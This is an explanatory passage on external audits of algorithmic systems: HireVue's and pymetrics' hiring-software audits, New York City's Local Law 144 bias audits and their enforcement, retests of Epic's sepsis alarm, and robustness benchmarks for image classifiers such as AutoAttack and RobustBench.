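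ORCAA mostly talked to people for its audit of HireVue, which it described as "an extended conversation", whereas Northeastern's team had mostly read code and run tests. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail and how that would affect them. It then reviewed HireVue's documents and drew up a list of remedies with the company. The published description explains how HireVue calculates impact ratios but reports none of the results.

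The conversations did turn up a problem that a check of impact ratios might have missed. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech, and this happened more often to candidates from some ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause. HireVue then let the algorithm score short answers, which closed the gap in referrals to human reviewers. ORCAA does not report whether the affected candidates then scored better or worse than they would have with a human reviewer. It also accepted HireVue's word that the company had carried out the remedies.

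ORCAA had written of HireVue's ready-made assessments that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In its press release, HireVue (2021) replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", which made the sentence seem to cover everything the company sold. HireVue also called the audited product "a representative use case", although ORCAA had warned that it was not necessarily representative and had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case. The choice of a difficult case helps HireVue's claim a little, since software that handles a hard case may handle easier ones, but that reasoning doesn't extend to a separate model built to predict one employer's sales figures.

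In a critique republished by Low (2021), a writer who had seen the audit accused HireVue of using a partial quotation and misleading phrasing. The writer also objected that the audit left out the assessments for which HireVue had been criticised, including facial analysis. The privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission a year earlier, partly over the company's use of facial recognition. HireVue announced the end of facial analysis on the same day as the audit. According to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021), the company said it had stopped in March 2020. But according to ORCAA's description, dated December 2020, new models no longer used visual features, while older ones would keep them until their next annual review.

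### Audit-washing

Critics call it audit-washing when a company uses an audit to make a product look better tested than it is. HireVue's press release is a fair example. A company can achieve most of this by choosing what the auditor examines, without falsifying any results.

The choice of cut-off is easy to overlook. pymetrics checked its models as if employers would take the top 50% or the top 30% of players. The model that Wilson and colleagues studied most closely also passed at stricter cut-offs, down to the top 20%. An employer that interviewed only the top 5% would be using the model outside that range but could still truthfully say it had passed an outside audit.

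Published audits probably have more favorable results than average, because a company that dislikes its results can withhold them if its contract allows. Northeastern's contract originally called for a report that pymetrics could give to its clients, and the public could read it because the auditors had insisted on the right to publish. HireVue released an eight-page description of its audit.

An auditor who hopes for more work also has a reason to be lenient. HireVue promised in its release that it and ORCAA would "continue to collaborate", and Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, announced the company's plans for more audits. ORCAA ends its description by praising HireVue for choosing to have an audit, which it treats as evidence that the company cares about fairness. Nothing suggests that ORCAA hid a fault, and the praise may well have been sincere, but a reader cannot tell whether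 it was meant to keep a client.

Defenders of commissioned audits can reply that the alternative is usually no audit. ORCAA noted that most companies never have one, and Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* called HireVue an example that other businesses should follow. Cooperation also gives auditors access, without which nobody outside pymetrics would have known that its software allowed a data scientist to release an unchecked model.

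pymetrics' cooperation even produced the study that embarrassed it. Bommasani and colleagues worked under publication terms much like Northeastern's, with a 30-day review and no veto. But they had the results of real applications, and could ask whether each job treated groups alike. Companies may be less willing to share such data in future, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. pymetrics' current owner, Harver, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, asked for comment.

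Reputation may keep auditors honest as well. O'Neil's name was worth paying for because she had criticised algorithms, and she would lose her reputation as a critic if she approved bad ones. This works only if somebody discovers that the approval was wrong. In the case of pymetrics, outsiders did not publish results for individual jobs until 2026, when the company already had a new owner.

### A trial of paying auditors differently

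The best evidence on whether payment changes what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements cost, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

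For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half carried on as before. For the other half, chosen at random, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
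- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the plants that had kept the old system, to check how honest its audits were. In that group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors placed 7% of plants over the limit when the true share was 59%, according to a summary of the trial by Duflo and colleagues.

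Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest people. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

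The Gujarat trial cannot show which of the four changes were effective, because every treated plant got all of them. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. The trial therefore does not prove that a central pool alone makes auditors honest. The old system shows that certificates and the threat of losing them achieve little when nobody repeats the measurements.

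### Would it work for AI?

Auditors of hiring software have the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors, who nudged reported emissions below the limit, and could be tempted to nudge a ratio from 0.78 to 0.81. Repeat checks might be easier for some software than for factories. A factory's emissions change from week to week, but pymetrics' models always give the same score for the same data, so a second auditor with the same files should reproduce the first one's figures exactly.

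Repeat checks catch false figures, however, and neither Northeastern nor ORCAA seems to have produced any. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a fixed format for the report, so everyone knew what a correct audit would contain. Bias has no agreed measure, so two randomly assigned auditors could honestly reach opposite verdicts on the same system, even if both were paid from a pool. Whoever runs the pool would also have to choose the measure, the cut-off and the data, and doing so would probably improve AI audits more than changing who pays the auditors.

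Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign at random, audits routine enough for a flat fee, and a regulator that could close a plant. AI auditing has far fewer interchangeable auditors, and a fee that suits a résumé screener may be wrong for a medical system. If no regulator acts on the reports, companies have less reason to improve when auditors report more honestly. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

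When NTIA consulted on AI accountability, businesses objected that compulsory outside audits would cost too much and that the methods were too immature. The cost objection is strongest for small companies. Northeastern received $104,465 for about four months' work on one product, and pymetrics also provided the computing. Spread over the 1,746 positions in the later dataset, that is about $60 each, but a start-up with two customers would have to recover the whole sum from them. Calculating impact ratios from existing records would be much cheaper than reading source code, so a law could require the ratios from everyone and a full inspection only where more is at stake.

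The second objection is harder to dismiss, because two respected teams audited similar products in the same year using almost entirely different methods. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* likewise argues that algorithms can make hiring fairer, but that nobody can count on this without meaningful standards. Waiting for standards before requiring audits also has a drawback, since few people will develop methods for audits that hardly anyone has to buy. NTIA partly addressed both objections by recommending that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems as needed, work with outside groups on guidelines for audits and auditors, and invest in the staff and tools to carry them out.

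## New York City requires an independent bias audit

pymetrics and HireVue volunteered for their audits. In July 2023 New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. According to Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, no other jurisdiction had ever required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

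### What the law requires

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules narrow this definition to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The law therefore does not cover an employer that treats a score as one of several equally important considerations.

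For a covered tool, the process runs as follows:

1. The employer, or the vendor that sells the tool, engages an independent auditor.
2. The auditor obtains records of people the tool has already assessed. If there are too few for a statistically significant result, the auditor can use "test data", which the rules define only as data that does not come from real use.
3. The auditor calculates a rate and an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two.
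4. The employer posts a summary on its website, including the number of people whose race or sex the auditor did not know.
5. The employer tells candidates at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.
6. A year later, the employer needs a new audit or has to stop using the tool.

If a tool decides who advances, the auditor compares selection rates. If it only gives scores, the auditor compares scoring rates, the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

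Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that the median is an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 are men, the women's impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

The rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) define an independent auditor as one capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, and anyone with a significant financial interest in either. However, they allow the employer or vendor to choose and pay the auditor. The audit is therefore still commissioned, although it is compulsory, and would get the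 same grade for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale as Northeastern's audit of pymetrics.

The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a new violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days). They add that the law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advert counts as a separate violation.

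The law sets no pass mark, although some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software free from bias. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination law would still apply, and a rejected applicant might find the published figure useful in court.

The law does not require auditors to test robustness or explainability. A tool could rank the same CV differently when the applicant changes the file format and still have perfect impact ratios. The notice to candidates has to list the characteristics the tool assesses, but nobody has to check that the list is accurate, and rejected applicants do not get a reason. The required ratios also do not cover age or disability.

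New York City's law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool picks good workers. Northeastern's audit of pymetrics didn't check this either. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that federal civil rights law judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. She calls civil rights law one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for such tools.

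### Employers that publish nothing

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). In a longer search, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated screening.

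An outsider cannot tell how many of the employers with no visible audit were breaking the law. When researchers find no audit on an employer's website, the employer may not use such a tool, or may give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have hidden the audit in an obscure corner of the site, never have heard of the law, or have seen the audit's results and decided that a fine was cheaper than a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

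Two employers can buy the same résumé screener and have different duties. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by the score needs an audit, while one that tells its recruiters to weigh the score equally with experience and education does not. The second employer's recruiters may still interview whoever scores highest, but only someone inside the company could find that out.

There is a reasonable case for limiting the law to tools that heavily influence hiring decisions, since a recruiter who glances at a score and then reads every application is not handing the decision to software. Each employer decides whether it is exempt, however, and has a reason to claim that it is. That reason is strongest for employers with bad results, because publishing a low impact ratio could attract a discrimination claim that costs far more than the city's fines.

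### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group. The city keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

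The final sample had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where stated, one type of job. Eleven auditors did the work, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but an audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the 386 ratios in Wright and colleagues' smaller collection were above 0.8. If an audit has 20 ratios, and each has an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. Real ratios are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how both figures can be right.

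Many of the groups are also small, and small groups produce low ratios by chance. A law that required a ratio of at least 0.8 for every group would have failed some harmless tools. This supports the city's decision not to set that pass mark. It is a weaker argument for requiring no response to a low ratio, because the city could have told employers to investigate and publish an explanation.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and 9% did not make clear which they used. In one case the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will usually show little bias if the sample is large enough, because they are unrelated to the applicants or the tool. In another case the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Job seekers can learn nothing from either result about how the software treats people.

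Real records have a different problem. Auditors can pool them across employers, which can hide a poor result at one employer. An employer that has never used a tool can rely entirely on other employers' records, and one that has used it need only add its own to the pool. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 white and 10,000 black applicants, and the tool selects 5,000 of the white applicants and 4,500 of the black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.90. One employer supplied 100 applicants from each group, of whom the tool selected 50 white applicants and 10 black applicants, a ratio of 0.20. Without that employer's records, the pooled ratio would have been 0.91. The employer can post the 0.90 on its website, and readers often could not tell how much of the data was its own.

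Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in audits posted by different companies. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to repeat some of the same calculations, probably because of pooling. The 116 audits therefore provide fewer than 116 separate sets of results.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The law requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits contained one that did. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools. The way DCI combined its data sometimes led it to compare groups with one that did not have the highest rate. The choice of comparison group can change an audit's conclusion. For example, if three groups have rates of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, the third group's ratio is 0.75 relative to the first and 0.90 relative to the second.

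Auditors and vendors still announced favorable results. One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed" its standards, even when it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. Either every tool was good enough, the standards were too easy, or failing results were not published.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

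Applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and many don't. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than had supplied it. The law lets the auditor leave these people out of the ratios if the summary states how many there are.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

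s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower rate assumes that the tool rejected all the missing people, and the upper rate assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each by the top group's rate, which is held fixed, gives the range for the impact ratio. The table shows the calculation for a group with 100 known applicants, 40 of them selected, when another 50 applicants' group is unknown and the top group's rate is 0.50.

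| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation, as the law allows | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All belong to this group, none selected | 40/150 = 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All belong to this group, all selected | 90/150 = 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Half belong to this group, none of them selected | 40/125 = 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Half belong to this group, all of them selected | 65/125 = 0.52 | 1.04 |

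The published ratio of 0.80 just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. At 1.20, this group would have a higher rate than the group that now has the top rate.

Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues made the milder assumption that the missing applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. The last two rows of the table illustrate this assumption for a group that makes up half of the known applicants.

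The 70% figure shows how little the audits establish, not that 70% of the ratios are really too low. The calculation takes the worst case for each group in turn, but the same missing people cannot all belong to every group. Some groups were also so small that a few missing people could change the ratio to almost any value. The 28% figure may be too reassuring, however, because people who expect discrimination could be more reluctant to state their race. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect such data and thought the missing applicants were unlikely to resemble the known ones.

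The employer can easily narrow this range because it knows whether the tool selected each person whose race is unknown. Suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50. At worst, all 30 rejected people and none of the 20 selected people belong to the group, which gives a rate of 40/130 and a ratio of 0.62. At best, all 20 selected people and none of the 30 rejected people belong to it, which gives a rate of 60/120 and a ratio of 1.00. Knowing that 20 were selected therefore narrows the range from 0.53–1.20 to 0.62–1.00. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report how many people of unknown race were selected.

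### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published report 2024-N-6 on the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The report called the system "ineffective".

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, describes the findings in detail. DCI sells bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to make test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

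The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations involving audit quality, the independence of the bias auditors, data and methods, and public posting. City officials did not use their formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though they could have done both.

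The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had published, so the city was relying on outsiders it had not asked to find the audits its law required. All 32 had published something, so the comparison does not cover employers that published nothing, who may well have committed the more serious breaches.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

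These refusals matter because few applicants could make a useful complaint. They rarely know whether a tool ranked them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

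The department has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has given the department more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, and Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate.

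### Would more independent auditors have helped?

If New York had assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, as in the Gujarat trial, they would still have used the same median cut-off and the same pooled records, with the same applicants missing. They could honestly have published a ratio of 0.90 for the employer whose own ratio was 0.20. These faults come from the rules for the test, and the city could correct them without changing who picks or pays the auditor. It could require ratios for each employer at the cut-off that employer uses, and forbid invented scores.

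Enforcement failures are a separate problem. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, only 13 of which were followed by a new one in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, but nobody was routinely checking. The law also requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool. That date was missing from 86% of audits, an omission that any official with a checklist could have spotted.

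Independence probably made a small difference. The law did not stop auditors from calculating bounds for missing data or refusing to certify random numbers, and both would have been easier for an auditor who did not need the client's business the next year. Some of the Comptroller's 17 possible violations concerned independence, although Timko and Schmidt do not say how many. Gerchick and colleagues also found tables in which a group's selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections beside it. Rounding could explain some of these mismatches, and the rest look more like carelessness than favouritism. Gujarat's regulator could distinguish carelessness from favouritism because engineers went back and repeated the readings. Nobody has published a comparable check of the New York audits against the employers' raw records.

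Auditors have also told researchers that they struggled to get the data they needed. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's training data or how the software works. The law puts its duties on employers because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Even an auditor with no ties to either would have had to rely on the records the employer and vendor supplied.

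### Other US hiring laws

Other US laws rely less on a published annual audit. California doesn't require testing, but under civil rights rules in force since October 2025, an employer accused of discriminating through an automated tool can cite its bias testing in its defence, and the accuser can cite a lack of testing. The quality of the testing and the employer's response to the results also count, which gives employers a reason to do more than calculate a ratio. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex obligations for employers there. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that called for regular assessments of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, but postponed it before it took effect. Bills in Congress and New Jersey have proposed similar duties. Federal law has never required a bias audit of hiring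 software, but the risk of a disparate impact claim has long given employers a reason to test. That reason is weakening as the federal government retreats from such claims.

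## Outside retests of a hospital sepsis alarm and of image classifiers

New York's auditors do not have to check whether a hiring tool still works when conditions change. Researchers have run this check on a hospital sepsis alarm and on image classifiers, after the developers of each had reported good results.

### A sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model calculates a score from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Staff get an alarm when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests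 Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

An external validation tests a model on people outside the data that its builder used. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The hospital was a customer of Epic, the model's developer, so the researchers had real patient records. Outsiders testing hiring software usually lack comparable data on applicants.

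Wong, Otles and colleagues mainly measured the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in the retest it was 0.63.

At an alarm threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. In 1,000 such stays, about 70 would involve sepsis. The alarm would go off in 180, but only about 23 of those would involve sepsis.

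### Why the two results differed

The study's senior author attributed the difference to how each side defined sepsis and its onset, not to a mistake by Epic, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic defined sepsis using hospital billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. Wong said in MedCity News's *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) that the model was "essentially trained to identify which patients will be billed for sepsis".

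A later study supports this explanation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a validation in which Cull and colleagues scored the same model against diagnosis codes and got 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

The timing of the scores mattered even more. A doctor might suspect sepsis at noon and order antibiotics, and the patient's score might then jump at one o'clock because the model counts antibiotics as a warning sign. If a test includes the one o'clock score, it counts as a correct prediction, although the doctor learned nothing from it. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,000 adults at Michigan, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

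| Scores included in the test | Chance that a patient with sepsis has the higher score |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 87% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

A builder could honestly report the first figure, and a critic could honestly report the last. The last figure is the most relevant to a hospital that wants early warning, because a doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection.

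Differences between hospitals' patients may also explain some of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan's hospital is a large referral centre, and such centres tend to get these patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration, had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first, and had used a low threshold that suited a rapid response team rather than ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more sepsis. It could not have changed the AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC compares patients' scores and does not depend on the alarm threshold.

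Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Wong, Otles and colleagues had cited these same patients, about 7% of the sepsis cases, as evidence of how little the model added. Whether finding them justifies alarms in about 6,900 stays depends on how long staff need to check each alarm.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems that had all trained it locally. The study excluded any score that came after the onset of sepsis.

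| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the outside test broadly confirmed the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

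The last row of the table makes the results somewhat less impressive. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The researchers followed this advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up almost a third of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model could give no reliable warning for any of them.

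The results also depend on whether the tester counts patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version, without local training, on 31,951 stays at a Boston-area hospital group. It reports 0.86 based on each patient's highest score. For patients who developed sepsis, this method uses only scores from the eight hours before onset, so it leaves out any earlier false alarms.

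When they instead tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and false alarms per true alarm rose from 6 to 24. With a patient's alarms muted for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals allow, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Local training probably helps, since Dutta and colleagues trained the model on their own hospitals' records and got an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon. But nurses receive the model's output as a series of alarms, so a hospital should want the hourly result as well as the more favorable one.

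### Testing for distribution shift

The most basic test for distribution shift is to try the model at a new site. The thresholds in the table show why each hospital needs its own test. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while MetroHealth needed a threshold of 35. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's setting, its alarm would have caught fewer cases, and the AUROC would not have shown the drop.

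Testers can also use data from after the training period. Dutta and colleagues trained the new version on visits to Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, from January to May 2023, and tested it on 198,494 visits from March to August 2024. The model ran silently, producing scores that staff did not see. The AUROC was 0.89, and a week-by-week check found no decline. For the same scores, the AUROC was 0.85 under a second official definition of sepsis and 0.94 under a third, so a hospital that changed its definition between two tests could mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift.

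Subgroups need their own tests, as they did in Gender Shades. For patients admitted from the emergency department at the Massachusetts hospitals, the AUROC was only 0.75. About two-thirds of all visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The model could easily rank them below a very sick patient, which raised the overall AUROC.

Subgroup tests also overlap with bias tests. Tuttle and colleagues found similar AUROCs across racial groups. But at the threshold Epic had recommended for initial testing, the alarm caught 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 and only 35% among those under 34. The younger group had just 54 cases, so its figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

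Monitoring after launch is difficult because the alarm changes the records that testers use to judge it. Under the definition in the Michigan-led study, a patient has sepsis only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alarm may prompt them to do both, which makes the alarm look correct. If the model and clinicians both miss a patient with sepsis, the records show no sepsis and the model's error isn't counted.

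Wong, Currey and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the launch. This is somewhat reassuring, but all four health systems had already used the first version's alarms, so the earlier records may have had the same problem. Doctors can reduce this problem by reading a sample of full patient records, including those of patients who never set off the alarm.

This work falls mostly to the hospital, which has the records and sees the changes in its patients. Banks keep in-house validation teams for such checks, but hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without validating them themselves, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues. Even a hospital that monitors accuracy carefully may not learn whether the alarm saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model saves lives. That study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis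 after a hospital introduced alerts, but it relied on billing codes and had no control group.

### Image classifiers and worst-case accuracy

Sepsis models face changes that nobody plans. Image classifiers can also face deliberate ones, since someone who alters an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers have published many classifiers that are supposed to resist this. They measure the resistance by worst-case accuracy, also known as robust accuracy:

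worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over |δ| ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is one of n test images, yᵢ is its correct label and δ is a change to the image no larger than ε. The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change. A common value of ε is 8/255, which lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8.

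Testers cannot try every permitted change to an image, so they use programs to search for one that causes an error. If the search finds none, the image counts as correctly classified. A poor search therefore gives a classifier a better score than a thorough search would, and a builder who searches badly has no bad result to investigate.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested classifiers from 35 papers with one standard suite, AutoAttack. The suite runs four attacks with fixed settings, and a classifier fails on an image if any of them succeeds. Three of the attacks need white-box access, and the fourth needs only black-box access.

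Of 49 ordinary classifiers, 48 scored lower than their authors had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points and 8 by more than 30. The remaining classifier's score differed from the reported one by 0.03 points. Nine further tests, on classifiers that add randomness to their answers, also all gave lower scores than reported.

Nearly all the accuracy figures fell on retesting, which does not show that the authors were biased, because an incomplete search for attacks can only overstate worst-case accuracy. The size of the drops is more worrying. One newer classifier had a reported accuracy of 66.9%, compared with 47.0% for a well-known method from 2018. Under AutoAttack the newer classifier scored 26.9% and the older one 44.0%, so a reader who relied on the published figures would have picked the less robust one.

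Croce and Hein attribute flawed robustness tests to poorly chosen attack settings and to defences that hide the gradients attacks follow. They found these problems even in papers that had tried to follow published guidelines. Some authors did not reply or could not supply their models, so the retest may have missed other weak models.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) turned the suite into a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*. The best classifier on its list for small photographs, with the 8/255 limit, has a worst-case accuracy of 73.71% and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary classifier has a worst-case accuracy of zero, though it classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly.

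A fixed test can become too easy. One RobustBench entry scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when testers added a search suited to that model, and another fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench publishes both figures and ranks each model by its lowest known result.

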